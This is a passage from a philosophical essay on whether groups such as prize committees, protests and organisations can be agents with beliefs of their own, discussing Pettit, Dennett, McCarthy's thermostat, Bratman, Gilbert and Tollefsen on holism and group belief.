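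The prize committee's three judgments don't show whether it is flexible in this way. Two committees could have identical records. The members of one might have an established way of dealing with tied votes, disqualified winners and authors who refuse the prize. The members of the other might have met once and agreed on a novel, with no idea what they would do if the author refused. The two committees would have the same attitudes, but only the first would meet Pettit's requirement.

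Flexibility is therefore different from breadth, because it depends partly on the attitudes that a group *would* form. Requiring flexibility does make the view more demanding than the phrase "three judgments" suggests, since a committee that can cope with refusals, ties and disqualifications must be able to form judgments about them. Pettit even says that a group agent's attitudes and habits of inference must form a relatively holistic web. Davidson might welcome this, but Pettit's web could consist entirely of attitudes about literary prizes.

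### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy went further than Pettit in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and attributed beliefs to a thermostat. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He attributed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

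McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these attributions to understand a simple thermostat, and he made them partly to provoke people who thought all such talk sloppy. But he argued that they meet reasonable criteria for attributing beliefs, because the beliefs come from observation, are consistent, and lead to actions that serve the goal. The attributions also describe what thermostats have in common even though different models measure temperature in different ways. He thought we can also discuss the beliefs of corporations, dogs and computer operating systems without supposing that they use English.

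The thermostat and the prize committee each have very few attitudes, but only the committee reasons from one belief to another. It uses its judgments about eligibility and merit to reach a judgment about who should get the prize. By Pettit's standard of flexibility, the thermostat is also more like the sunflower than the robot, because it responds to a single quantity and can only switch the heating on or off.

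*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another way to separate these cases. An animal may seek food in many ways in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical mechanism covers exactly those behaviours, so saying that it wants food tells us what they have in common. Saying that a simple thermostat wants a room at 65 degrees adds little, because one mechanism accounts for every movement of the switch. The prize committee passes this test more easily. It could notify the winner by letter, by telephone or through her agent, and all of these acts would carry out the committee's decision.

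So Pettit can say that a narrow set of attitudes is enough to make the robot and the committee agents without saying the same of the thermostat.

### When a narrow system has no definite content

Dennett also discusses a thermostat. He is at first willing to credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, but then points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism would work unchanged if we attached it to different equipment to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore suggests saying only that it believes "the A is too F", where the letters have no particular meaning.

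He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye to recognise people shivering and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. It learns some geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more possible causes and more uses in reasoning, and by this stage the device would be useless for controlling a train.

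Dennett says that at the start, many interpretations of the thermostat's states fit its internal organisation equally well. Each new connection rules some out, until in practice only one fits, although others always remain possible in principle. He thinks there is no moment at which the device suddenly starts to represent the world.

McCarthy's definition of belief makes the problem for narrow systems more precise. Let B be a scheme that specifies which sentences a machine believes in each of its states. Several schemes may be reasonably good, because they all make sense of what the machine does. McCarthy then says:

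- The machine believes p in state s if and only if *every* reasonably good scheme assigns p to it in state s.

If the good schemes of interpretation disagree about everything, the machine has no beliefs that we can specify. McCarthy compared the search for a scheme to solving a cryptogram. He wrote that people almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short. Dennett uses the same comparison to explain why we rarely find two radically different interpretations of a human being. A system with three attitudes is like a very short cryptogram, so there may be several equally good ways to interpret it.

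The example of the improved thermostat partly supports Pettit's idea that an agent can have rich attitudes in one domain. The device acquires more definite content as it gains connections to heating, fuel and cold weather, and it doesn't need opinions about music or money in general. But the example counts against the claim that *any* narrow set of rational attitudes is enough, since the original thermostat's few states had no definite meaning apart from the equipment around them.

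One could reply that the equipment a thermostat is connected to determines what its beliefs are about. Dennett says that the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler. McCarthy likewise allows the choice of a good scheme to depend on the machine's surroundings, and nobody would interpret a living-room thermostat as having beliefs about trains. But Dennett considers this a very thin sort of meaning, since attaching the thermostat to something else could change it completely.

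We can apply this to the prize committee by replacing the words in its record with letters. The committee awards the prize to a novel (C) if and only if the novel is eligible (A) and the best entry (B), so its record becomes "A, B, therefore C". Pettit describes one court that finds a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care, and another that does so if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. A finding of liability by either court would also become "A, B, therefore C". The logical connections are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from connectedness alone whether a record is about novels, injuries or contracts. We need either the words or some knowledge of what the group does next.

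### Talking to a group

A person who deals with the committee does have its statements. Later in his chapter, Pettit argues that groups with rational unity are even persons in a limited sense. An animal can have rational attitudes without being answerable for them, but a person can avow hers (acknowledge them as her own), and others can then criticise her if she fails to live up to them. Pettit thinks groups can avow attitudes too, and calls them "properly conversable interlocutors".

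He compares a political party with the public. An opinion poll might show that the public favours lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. We couldn't fairly accuse the public of inconsistency, because each person in the poll might have consistent views. But if a party announced all three policies, we could ask it to explain itself.

*Five elements of group agency* adds that a group's official statements differ from a person's reports about herself. Someone who says she believes something and then acts otherwise can plead that she misjudged her own mind. A group can't use this excuse, because when its authorised voice says that the group has an attitude, that makes it true. If the group also pledges to do something, it can't excuse itself later by saying that it changed its mind. We can therefore recognise a group agent more easily than the robot, whose behaviour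 we would have to watch in many situations. For example, we can ask a company whether it will look into a complaint, and hold it to the answer.

An interlocutor, however, seems to need to understand more than a robot does. The robot's sensors detect only objects on the table, but a letter to the prize committee can be about anything. One reader might write that the chair is married to the winner, and another that chapter nine copies an old travel book. Somebody has to know about marriage, bias and plagiarism to see why these letters matter. The committee can refuse to discuss questions outside its remit, but somebody must first recognise that they are outside it. If the committee could only repeat its three judgments, it would hardly be an interlocutor.

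Pettit can accept much of this, because it doesn't require the committee to have adopted judgments about marriage or travel books before the letters arrived. He allows a group to endorse facts that its members perceive or remember, and they could presumably read its letters for it too. He also sets a low standard for such persons, describing them as "bloodless, bounded and crudely robotic". A group may have to work hard to figure out what its own judgments commit it to. So an interlocutor needs more understanding than a robot, but it may commit itself on very few subjects. Schmitt and Pettit can still disagree about whether the understanding has to belong to the group.

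### Where the committee's judgments get their meaning

The robot is a good counterexample to the claim that every agent needs attitudes on diverse topics, at least for anyone who agrees that it is an agent. It supports the prize committee's case less directly, because the committee has far fewer beliefs on record than its task requires. The robot needs only its representations of a bottle's position and shape to set the bottle upright. Paying a novelist requires supporting beliefs in addition to the committee's three judgments.

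In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit recognises that a group's disposition to draw conclusions from its premises ultimately depends on an unvoiced belief that all the members share. He also argues that the members must think of the group's attitudes as *ours*. They might notice that a certain committee has accepted two premises, but they won't draw the conclusion on its behalf unless they also judge that they are that committee.

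A longer record couldn't remove this reliance altogether. Pettit points out that members can't vote on every procedure they follow, because each vote would need a procedure, which would itself need a vote. He compares this to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If we had to add every principle of inference to an argument as a further premise, we would always need another principle to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion. A group, whether a ministry or a prize committee, must therefore rely partly on things its members simply do.

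Pettit explains what gives the record its meaning in a reply to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who hold that a state needs something beyond the right functional organisation, such as a history of natural selection or training, to have a definite content. He says that a group's judgments inherit definite contents from the words its members use to express them. This solves the problem about the letters, since the committee adopted a sentence about a novel and not the formula "A, B, therefore C". It also distinguishes the committee from McCarthy's thermostat. McCarthy says that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's, but the committee's members use their sentences themselves when they deliberate.

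But those words have definite meanings only because people with many other beliefs use them. In his reply, Pettit does not make clear who these people must be. If the words' ordinary English meaning is enough, a committee whose members blindly follow a manual can still make judgments about novels. If the members must understand the words, the committee's three judgments have their content only because its members have many beliefs about books.

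## The view that members supply the supporting beliefs

Popescu agrees with Schmitt that an agent's beliefs need the support of a complex system of other beliefs, but she denies that the agent itself must hold that system. When two people move a sofa, the pair may believe only that there is an agreement to move it. Each person separately believes that the sofa is too heavy for one person, that two can manage it, and that it shouldn't stay where it is. These beliefs support the agreement even if the pair doesn't hold them.

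Popescu adds that the members' beliefs can be inconsistent with one another, just as a person can unknowingly base a belief on inconsistent ones. For example, one judge on the prize committee might vote for a novel because she thinks its narrator is lying, and another because he thinks the narrator is honest. They can't both be right, but the committee can still consistently judge the novel the best entry.

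Conflicting beliefs are less of a problem for the committee than for a person. A person who notices that her own beliefs conflict has to give one up, but the two judges could discover that they disagree and both still have good reason to vote as before. It is less clear what it means for the committee's judgment to *rest on* the judges' beliefs. A person's belief rests on her other beliefs if she reasons from them. Popescu says that group beliefs emerge from the beliefs of individuals, and explains this mainly with an example.

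### A protest with one dissenter

In Popescu's example, some citizens protest against a member of the government who was involved in an event that angered them. After a second event, a much larger crowd protests because the government had failed to solve the problems that led to that event. Many people join both protests. At the second, the protesters use placards and slogans to call for the whole government to resign, and it does.

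One participant, x, attends both protests but doesn't support the call for the government to resign. She tells her friends that she is still protesting only against the official, who will also lose her position if the government falls. X has no placard saying this and doesn't try to persuade anyone, and nobody else in the crowd shares her view.

Popescu thinks the crowd believes that the government is corrupt or incompetent. A television reporter would assume that the crowd is rational and means what its placards say. These assumptions would help her explain why the protesters gather outside the government building, why they shout slogans against the government rather than for it, and why the government resigns. She would need a quite different explanation for mass hysteria, such as the dancing plague of 1518.

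The protesters' individual beliefs conflict. Some think the government made effective economic decisions but neglected other institutions, while others think it made no effective decisions at all. Popescu says that such beliefs can still support one consistent collective belief. X's belief about the official doesn't support that collective belief, but anyone who saw her at the protest would take her for one of those demanding the government's resignation.

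Popescu also suggests that we may have to consider x irrational, because x rejects the crowd's message but helps to send it. This seems too harsh. X wants the official to lose her job, and the protest may well achieve that, so it makes sense for x to join.

### A group belief or a public message

The placards show that the crowd is sending a message, but they don't show that the crowd believes it. A petition also has a clear message, but thousands of people may sign it for incompatible reasons, and we don't usually think that they form a single believer. The reporter could explain everything she sees by supposing that most of the protesters individually want the government to resign and know that the others do too.

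On the functional definition, a belief should respond to evidence. Suppose the protesters hear that the government tried to prevent the second event but parliament stopped it. Some might go home, some might refuse to believe the news, and others might write new placards, but the crowd has no procedure for turning these reactions into a revised view of its own. Similarly, if the prime minister offered to dismiss only the official, x would be satisfied and most of the others would not, but nobody could accept or refuse the offer on the crowd's behalf. The protesters are like Pettit's strangers on the beach in that nothing determines what they would do as a group if their circumstances changed.

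Popescu relies on Gilbert's view that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". To be jointly committed, the members must openly express their readiness to let it become the group's belief. On Gilbert's view, a member's private doubts needn't matter. Popescu finds evidence of a joint commitment in the way protesters react when the media describe them as confused or lacking a purpose. But each protester might resent this as a description of herself. It would be better evidence if the protesters rebuked someone for announcing in the crowd's name that the government should stay.

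So the protest illustrates how members' conflicting beliefs could support a group belief, but it is less convincing as evidence that this crowd has one. We would have more reason to attribute a belief to a protest movement whose organising committee drew up demands, replied to offers and corrected mistakes.

### From shared plans to rules of procedure

Procedures of this kind are central to Bratman's theory. Roth (2023) explains in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency* that Bratman starts with small groups and gradually extends his account to large institutions.

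In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) begins with one person's plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves many details open, such as how to get from the airport to her house. But it gives him a reason to buy a plane ticket, rules out a trip to Paris instead, and normally stays in place unless he learns something new. For Bratman, intentions are the parts of a planning system that play these roles.

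Two people can share an intention to travel to Boston in the same way as the two who intend to wash the dishes together. Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention, so they wouldn't share the intention if each meant to throw the other into the trunk of a car. In Bratman's full account, each is also disposed to keep the intention only as long as the other does. Their intentions then coordinate their actions much as one person's plan coordinates what he does at different times. They don't need the same reasons, as in Bratman's (2014) example of two people who paint a house together, one because he can't stand its colour and the other because he can't stand the mildew.

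This account doesn't apply directly to a large organisation. An employee can hardly intend the actions of thousands of colleagues she has never heard of, and an organisation can replace its staff without giving up its plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, Bratman deals with this by using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. Hart holds that people who follow a social rule behave in a regular way and also treat the rule as a standard, criticising themselves and others for breaking it. Bratman explains this attitude as a shared policy, roughly a shared intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises.

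Only some members have to share the policy. Bratman calls these members the *kernel*. The *penumbra* is made up of people who follow the rule for other reasons, such as avoiding a penalty. They have these reasons because the kernel accepts the rule. On the prize committee, three judges might accept majority voting as the committee's way of choosing a winner, while the other two go along with it for the fee, and all five votes would count equally.

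In a review of Ludwig's 2017 book *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman discusses a similar example from Scott Shapiro, in which a judge does her job only to get paid. Ludwig's theory implies that she isn't a member of the state, because she doesn't accept its rules in the required sense. Ludwig doubts that there are such officials, but Bratman thinks there could be. He suggests that the judge can still be a member if her reasons for doing the job exist because other people accept the rules. Members can therefore supply supporting beliefs without sharing the group's purposes. For example, the committee's treasurer might know how to pay a prize but have no interest in fiction.

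Roth asks why the theory still needs shared intentions if so many people in an institution merely cope with its rules. Bratman can answer that people in the penumbra have reasons to comply that depend on the kernel. But a rule might survive if everyone followed it only because everyone else did, so it isn't obvious that every institution needs a kernel.

The most important rules for Bratman's purposes are social rules of procedure, which determine how the institution settles questions and who has the authority to settle them. One example is "The novel with the most votes wins". A large organisation has many interlocking rules of this kind, and the result of one procedure can become the subject of another. If a drug company decides to produce penicillin, for example, its advertising department has to decide how to advertise it. Overarching rules resolve conflicts between departments.

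### When a procedure's output is an intention

Bratman calls the results of these procedures *outputs*. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that Bratman counts the institution as intending an action if a rule of procedure favours that action, and as accepting a proposition if the rule favours that proposition. An acceptance is a belief only if it closely follows the evidence. An oil company that decides what to accept about climate change partly by considering its profits accepts a proposition without believing it.

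An entry in the minutes isn't enough. The output must be what Bratman calls *crystallised*, meaning that people's attitudes form a web that favours it over a period of time. According to Brown, a crystallised output belongs to the institution if and only if it meets these conditions:

1. It is consistent with the institution's other outputs, or an authorised rule for resolving conflicts permits it.
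2. It tends to shape later thought and action in the relevant ways.
3. The members' beliefs about the means and the relevant facts don't diverge too much in ways that affect how the output functions, unless something compensates for the divergence.

Bratman treats the third condition as a consequence of the second. Suppose two novels entered for the prize have the same title, and the judges vote for that title without realising they have different books in mind. The secretary writes to one author and the treasurer sends the cheque to the other. The minutes contain a clear result, but it can't guide the members towards giving the prize to one author rather than the other.

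Now suppose the judges agree on the book, but the treasurer wrongly believes prize money goes to the publisher. The secretary checks every payment and corrects the name on the cheque. The treasurer and the secretary disagree about who should receive the money, but the committee's procedure corrects for the treasurer's mistake, and the money reaches the novelist.

When an output meets the conditions, it can play the roles that Bratman attributes to a person's intention. After the vote, for example, the members find out where the novelist lives and don't promise the same money to anyone else. Bratman concludes that the output is an intention of the committee. In *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, Bratman (2021) says that such intentions require neither a corresponding shared intention nor a "dense, holistic institutional subject". The members of the kernel must share a policy of following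 the voting rule, but they needn't share an intention that this novel win.

The third condition also limits the kind of inconsistency that Popescu allows. Her protesters disagree about whether the government's economic decisions were effective. This disagreement is about facts, but it doesn't prevent a joint protest because both sides will shout the same slogans in the same place. If they disagreed about which building the government was in, there might be no joint protest. So Popescu is right that inconsistent beliefs can support a group's attitude, but only if the inconsistency doesn't stop the group from acting on that attitude.

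On this view, if the members disagree too much about the relevant facts, the committee doesn't have the intention. Their beliefs therefore matter more than they would if they only helped the committee carry out an intention it already had.

### A web spread over the participants

Bratman still has to answer the argument from holism. In his review of Ludwig's book, he identifies a version of it as Ludwig's primary reason for denying that institutions are agents:

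1. An individual can act intentionally only if she has a web of related attitudes that helps to explain what she does.
2. The same is true of any agent.
3. Institutions don't have such a web.
4. So institutions are not agents.

Ludwig says that a committee's mind can be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". This argument is close to Schmitt's, although it doesn't require beliefs on diverse topics. List and Pettit reject the third step for some groups. Bratman is willing to accept the third step but questions the second. He suggests that individual agency is only one species of intentional agency. If so, something could be true of every individual agent without being true of every agent, just as every bird has feathers but not every animal does.

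In the review, Bratman left open whether anyone could defend a theory of this sort, and he then defended one in his 2022 book. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (Hindriks 2023) describes Bratman's theory as one in which institutional agents form only a limited range of mental states.

Bratman still thinks that an institution's intentions need some background. According to Roth, he holds that the participants' attitudes form a rich web distributed among them, although the institution itself has no substantial web of attitudes. This would explain why holism seems so plausible for one person. A novelist who intends to post a letter is unlikely to succeed unless she has beliefs about stamps and postboxes. The committee's intention to pay her would be just as useless if nobody knew how to write a cheque, but it is enough if the treasurer knows. Bratman can therefore agree that an intention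 needs a background of beliefs while denying that they must all belong to whoever has the intention.

### Helping the committee or belonging to its mind

The prize committee's members supply the meaning of its words, factual background, inferences and perception, and they carry out its decisions. Each of these contributions might only help the committee to act, or it might be part of the committee's mind. A third possibility is that a member's belief helps to make up a judgment of the committee without being one of the committee's own beliefs. Similarly, the activity of a person's nerve cells is more than a tool she uses, because it helps to make up her beliefs, but a nerve cell has no beliefs that she must therefore share.

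The meaning of the words seems to fit this third description, if Pettit is right that a group's judgments get their content from the words its members use. The members can use the word "entry" without adopting a definition on the committee's behalf, so the committee doesn't need a separate belief about what an entry is.

On Bratman's theory, the kernel has to understand the procedure well enough to follow it, but this might not require much knowledge of books. Even members who blindly followed a manual might satisfy his conditions.

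New members may also understand a rule's words differently. Bratman allows an institution to persist when successive groups of people follow similar rules and there is a suitable causal connection between them. If the original judges took "novel" to exclude comics and their successors don't, the committee could keep the same written rule but start to admit comics. The new members' understanding would then have changed what the rule means in practice, even if nobody had voted to change it.

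The treasurer's belief that the novelist can cash a cheque is part of the factual background. It helps the committee pay her, but the committee could manage just as well if the secretary believed this instead or if the members agreed to send cash. There is little reason to count it as the committee's own belief while the committee's procedures don't use it. This would change if the members voted to accept that she could cash a cheque and then treated that as settled in later decisions, whatever they privately thought.

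An inference is a better candidate for being part of the committee's mind. When the chair privately prefers another novel but concludes that the winning one should get the prize, she is reasoning from the committee's premise, not her own opinion. Some critics of group agency, including Seumas Miller, object that all such reasoning takes place in individuals' heads (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Social Institutions"). That seems true of the chair's thinking, but it doesn't settle on whose behalf she is thinking. If an inference belongs to whoever accepts its premises and is bound by its conclusion, this one belongs to the committee, even though the chair draws it.

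The committee can get evidence from its members' perception, since it can endorse what they see. But a judge's eyesight is not part of the committee's mind, just as the postal service that delivered the book is not. It is less clear what the committee knows if a judge sees something important and doesn't mention it.

Writing and posting the cheque carries out the committee's intention, and the committee could pay a bank to do it. But if no member were disposed to act on the vote or to ask anyone else to do so, the vote would not guide anything, and by Bratman's second condition it would not be an intention. The members' readiness to act is therefore part of the intention.

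### Roth's objection

Roth doubts that something must be an intention just because it functions like one. A functional role might distinguish intentions from the other states in a person's mind, but it doesn't follow that everything with a similar role in a community is a mental state. Similarly, we can distinguish a bishop from the other pieces on a chessboard by the way it moves, but someone who walks diagonally across a town square isn't a chess piece. Roth adds that a state with the right role is arguably an intention only if the same subject also has a rich set of other mental states.

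According to Roth, Bratman thinks the lack of such a background shows only that institutional intentions are a distinct kind of intention. Roth is asking whether they are intentions at all, so this answer is incomplete. *Functionalisms and the Philosophy of Action* (2024) raises the same question about Bratman's work, and also asks how to stop functional explanations from proliferating. An insect colony might settle on a nest site, carry its eggs there and stop exploring other places. If the functional role were enough for an intention, the colony might have one too.

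Bratman can distinguish the committee from the colony because the committee's decision comes from a procedure that the participants understand and accept, and they criticise one another for ignoring it. But this distinction depends on the participants' attitudes as well as the role of the output. Roth thinks the distributed web is also why his own objection doesn't trouble Bratman. He accepts this reply, but notes that the participants' attitudes may not provide a unified reason for what the institution does.

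The remaining disagreement is about whether the background must belong to the same subject as the intention. Stich's example of Mrs T might seem to show that it must. If she had had a nurse in her last weeks who knew all about President McKinley and what it is to be assassinated, the nurse's knowledge would not have meant that Mrs T still believed he was assassinated. By the same reasoning, the treasurer's knowledge of cheques might seem not to help the committee to have an intention.

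The members use their knowledge to interpret and carry out the committee's decisions, while the nurse's knowledge has no effect on what Mrs T says about McKinley. This difference doesn't seem to be enough, because if the nurse whispered the right answer whenever anyone asked Mrs T a question, we would probably say that the nurse understood the answers and Mrs T didn't. A better reply is that Mrs T has a mind of her own, apart from the nurse's, and we can see that it has lost the relevant beliefs. The committee has no separate mind that could fail to understand what all its members understand. That stops the example from refuting Bratman, but Ludwig could use the same fact to argue that only the five people understand, and that there is no further agent.

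Bratman's theory also explains a committee's intentions better than its beliefs. Brown objects that Bratman has no adequate account of an institution's evidence, which he needs to distinguish its beliefs from mere acceptances. Bratman can more easily explain why the committee intends to pay the novelist than why it believes, rather than merely accepts, that her book is eligible.

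## The view that organisations hold many beliefs of their own

Schmitt, Pettit and Bratman disagree about whether groups are agents, but all think a group's own attitudes typically cover few subjects. That is easier to accept for a prize committee than for a government. In *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, Tollefsen (2025) gives examples of how freely people credit institutions with knowledge. Products sold in California carry warnings about chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer and birth defects". According to a book based on leaked documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, the company had been aware for more than thirty years that cigarettes are addictive, while denying it in public. If people can truthfully say such things about institutions on many subjects, then some groups hold many beliefs of their own, and the second of the three conflicting claims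 is false.

### Explaining organisations by what they believe

Tollefsen (2002) argued in *Organizations as true believers* that organisations really have beliefs. If petrol prices rise, for example, we can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles by assuming that it is rational, wants to avoid losing money on them, and believes that people are less likely to buy them when petrol is expensive. Similarly, a navy's published rules of engagement help us explain why its ships open fire during a blockade. Under certain conditions, the ships fire at anyone the navy believes has hostile intent.

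Tollefsen's book *Groups as Agents* (2015) defends such explanations with interpretivism, a theory that applies Dennett's approach to belief to organisations. Tollefsen adds that the theory explains what attitudes are as well as how we detect them. On this theory, Ford's belief about petrol is a disposition of the whole company, not a state inside it.

Interpretivism makes it easy for an organisation to hold many beliefs. We could hardly attribute that one belief to Ford without also attributing to it the beliefs that large vehicles use more petrol and that lower prices attract buyers. Holism, which Schmitt used to argue against group agents, would then be a reason to attribute more beliefs to Ford rather than none.

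The same reasoning does not show that the prize committee holds the supporting beliefs itself. The committee reliably sends the cheque to the novelist and not to the printer, but we can explain this by what the treasurer believes, and we predict nothing more by adding that the committee believes it too. Ford is different if it would discount its large vehicles whoever ran the pricing department. Someone who followed only the individual managers would miss this pattern, just as Dennett's Martians missed what different ways of ordering shares have in common. If one owner made every decision at Ford on a whim, there would be no such pattern, and the owner's beliefs would be enough to explain what Ford did.

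In a review of Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents*, Ritchie points out that Tollefsen assumes interpretivism without arguing for it. Ritchie also asks who the interpreter is. Two people may interpret Ford differently, and either may be wrong, but whether Ford believes it should cut its prices shouldn't depend on who is interpreting it. An idealised interpreter might solve this problem, though we would then need to know what that interpreter would take into account.

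Tollefsen has since become more cautious. In 2025 she argued that attributing attitudes to institutions helps to shape them, much as a man who tells a friend that he intends to go to the gym gives the friend a reason to expect him there. Treating banks as agents, for example, made them more like agents. After a court treated a bank as knowing facts that were spread across several employees, banks changed their procedures, and most now track deposits with software. Tollefsen says that one can accept this account without deciding whether institutions really have minds, because the practice may only regulate individual people. The account therefore explains why it is useful to talk about an organisation's beliefs, but doesn't show that the organisation has them.

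### A point of view that several people share

Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) starts from the agent's own deliberation rather than an observer's predictions. Rovane defines an agent as a point of view committed to overall rational unity, which she takes to include ranking one's preferences to decide what to do. Such a point of view need not belong to exactly one human being. Several people can form a single point of view if they have a project that gives them reason to deliberate as one.

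Suppose six engineers are designing a bridge. Privately, one thinks the budget is too small and another would rather build a tunnel. But when they work on the bridge, they all reason from the budget and route the team has settled on, and if two of the team's assumptions conflict, they treat the conflict as the team's problem. Rovane could say that the team has its own point of view, although this point of view doesn't include everything the engineers think.

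Tollefsen's earlier work *Interpreting Organizations* also argues that organisations have a rational point of view, which it describes as a place from which an agent deliberates and "a locus of authority and responsibility". Having such a point of view helps to distinguish Ford from a storm, which doesn't deliberate even though we may predict its path too.

The breadth of a group's shared point of view depends on its project. The engineers need a common view on steel, the river, traffic, planning law and money, while the prize committee can complete its project by agreeing on much less. Rovane's account therefore allows a group to have broad attitudes of its own but does not imply that every group agent has them.

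### Believing something as a body

Gilbert's account of joint commitment, which Popescu applied to the protest, explains how a group comes to believe something as a body. In *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, Broncano-Berrocal quotes her explanation that a joint commitment to a goal requires people to "emulate as best they can a single body" with that goal.

In *Group Belief*, Shokri (2025) illustrates the account with ten friends who want to go camping. Each friend's first choice is unacceptable to the others, so they settle on Banff. According to Gilbert, the friends can believe as a group that Banff is the best place to camp even if none of them believes it individually. Each friend is then answerable to the others, who could rebuke them for openly acting against the group's view.

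On this account, a group can have beliefs on any subject, but its members must openly commit themselves, and nobody on the prize committee has ever thought to do this for the belief that novels have authors. Gilbert could perhaps reply that a single body that believed a novel was the best entry would also believe that it had an author, so members who emulate such a body must act as if the group believes both. One commitment would then bring many unspoken beliefs with it, but it would be hard to say where they end, because a single person who judges novels also has beliefs about love, war and the weather.

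### What follows from three judgments

A group's unspoken beliefs might include whatever follows logically from its record. Suppose the residents' association has answered yes to three independent questions, so that its record contains these judgments:

- A: The benches should be green.
- B: The fair should be in June.
- C: The association should keep bees.

A, B and C can each be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. We can build further propositions from A, B and C using "and", "or", "not" and "if". We count two propositions as one if they are logically equivalent, meaning that they are true in exactly the same combinations. Since a proposition can be either true or false in each of the 8 combinations, there are 2⁸ = 256 different propositions.

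According to the record, A, B and C are all true, so only one of the 8 combinations is consistent with it. A proposition follows from the record if and only if it is true in that combination. It can be true or false in each of the other 7, so 2⁷ = 128 propositions follow. The remaining 128 are their negations, which contradict the record. In general, we can build 2 to the power 2ⁿ propositions from n independent judgments, and half of them follow.

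| Independent judgments | Combinations | Propositions | Propositions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |

One of the 128 is "If the association should keep bees, the fair should be in June." Another is "Either the benches should be green or the association shouldn't keep bees." All but one of the 128 concern benches, the fair and bees. The exception is a logical truth, which holds in every combination and so gives no information about anything. None of them is about what a bee is. A group can therefore have many implied beliefs about very few subjects.

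The prize committee has fewer beliefs even by a simple count, because its judgments are not independent. Under its rule, a novel gets the prize if and only if it is eligible and the best entry. Only 4 combinations of truth values for these three claims fit the rule, so the rule leaves 16 distinct propositions, and 8 of them follow from the committee's record.

These numbers are also too high if believing something requires more than being committed to it. People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and Pettit asks groups to draw conclusions only within feasible limits. Broncano-Berrocal mentions the claim that nobody could have only one belief. If implied propositions counted as beliefs, a group with one judgment would automatically have more than one belief, because any judgment implies logical truths. A holist would be unlikely to accept that as enough.

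The things a group takes for granted are more likely to introduce new subjects. When the association voted to keep bees, it presumably relied on there being no local law against beehives, and it would reconsider if it learned of one. But the members may never have thought about the law, and a group may rely on something without having a belief about it, just as someone can rely on a floor without any belief about its joists. The association more clearly has a belief about the law if its secretary looks it up and reports that hives are legal, and the association plans accordingly.

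### Beliefs or acceptances

K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers would object that none of this gives a group any beliefs, because groups only accept propositions. According to Broncano-Berrocal, they usually argue by identifying a property that makes something a belief, and then claiming that people's beliefs have this property but groups' views don't.

One such property is that we can't choose our beliefs. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, no member of a philosophy department thinks Jane is the most qualified candidate for a job, but the department agrees to say she is because the administration is most likely to approve her. Meijers argues that groups can adopt or abandon a view for such practical reasons, whatever the evidence, without being open to criticism, but that individuals can't do this with their beliefs.

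Acceptance may also be tied to a particular context. Shokri describes two chess players who agree to use a captured black queen as a second white queen. They treat it as white for the rest of the game, but neither believes it is white. Shokri objects that Gilbert's account can't distinguish a group that believes something from one that is only pretending, since the members could make a joint commitment in both cases.

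A third objection is that groups integrate their views poorly. People should try to fit their beliefs into a larger view, but Understanding Society's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) contrasts the unity of a person's action with the "fundamental disunity" of an organisation's. Tollefsen quotes the 9/11 Commission, which wrote that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew" because it had no effective way of sharing its knowledge. Poor integration matters most for whether a group's beliefs are broad. If an agency has files on a hundred subjects but its departments never use each other's files, it may be more like a hundred narrow believers than one broad one.

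Gilbert has replied to the objection about choice in several ways, as Broncano-Berrocal explains. She says that although the members' wills help to produce the group's belief, it doesn't follow that the *group* chose it. She also says it may be just as unclear whether individual beliefs have the disputed property. And she thinks a theory of belief must cover everything people unquestioningly call belief, unless there is a good reason not to.

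Her first reply doesn't work for every group. A board that votes to adopt an optimistic sales forecast to please investors seems to have chosen that view, but organisations also form views that nobody chooses. When a customer fails to pay, a firm's accounting system records the debt, and the firm sends reminders and sets money aside, whether or not the directors like it. This record responds to evidence and guides what several departments do, so it is more like a belief than the forecast is. The philosopher Kay Mathiesen argues that a group's views can aim at truth and be rational in light of the evidence even if they are not beliefs in the full sense.

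The case of Brown & Williamson shows why we shouldn't simply identify an organisation's beliefs with its official positions. The company's official position was that it didn't know smoking was dangerous, but its efforts to hide the evidence make more sense if it believed that it was. This also counts against Pettit's claim that a group has whatever attitude its authorised voice says it has. Pettit could still say that the company was answerable for its denials, and that this is why we accuse it of lying.

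People also fail to connect what they know, so the objection about integration doesn't show that organisations have no beliefs. A doctor might warn patients about a drug and forget that her father takes it, but she would normally see the connection if someone mentioned both facts together. To have one broad set of beliefs, an organisation needs a comparable way for information in one department to affect what another does. The commission criticised the FBI for lacking this, so it apparently thought that such an organisation could and should have it.

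### What the members' attitudes leave open

In *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, Epstein (2022) argues that in most groups, the members' attitudes don't determine everything the group believes. He calls the opposing thesis "Members Only" and allows that it may be true of some simple groups. Someone who accepts it for organisations might conclude that they can't have many beliefs of their own.

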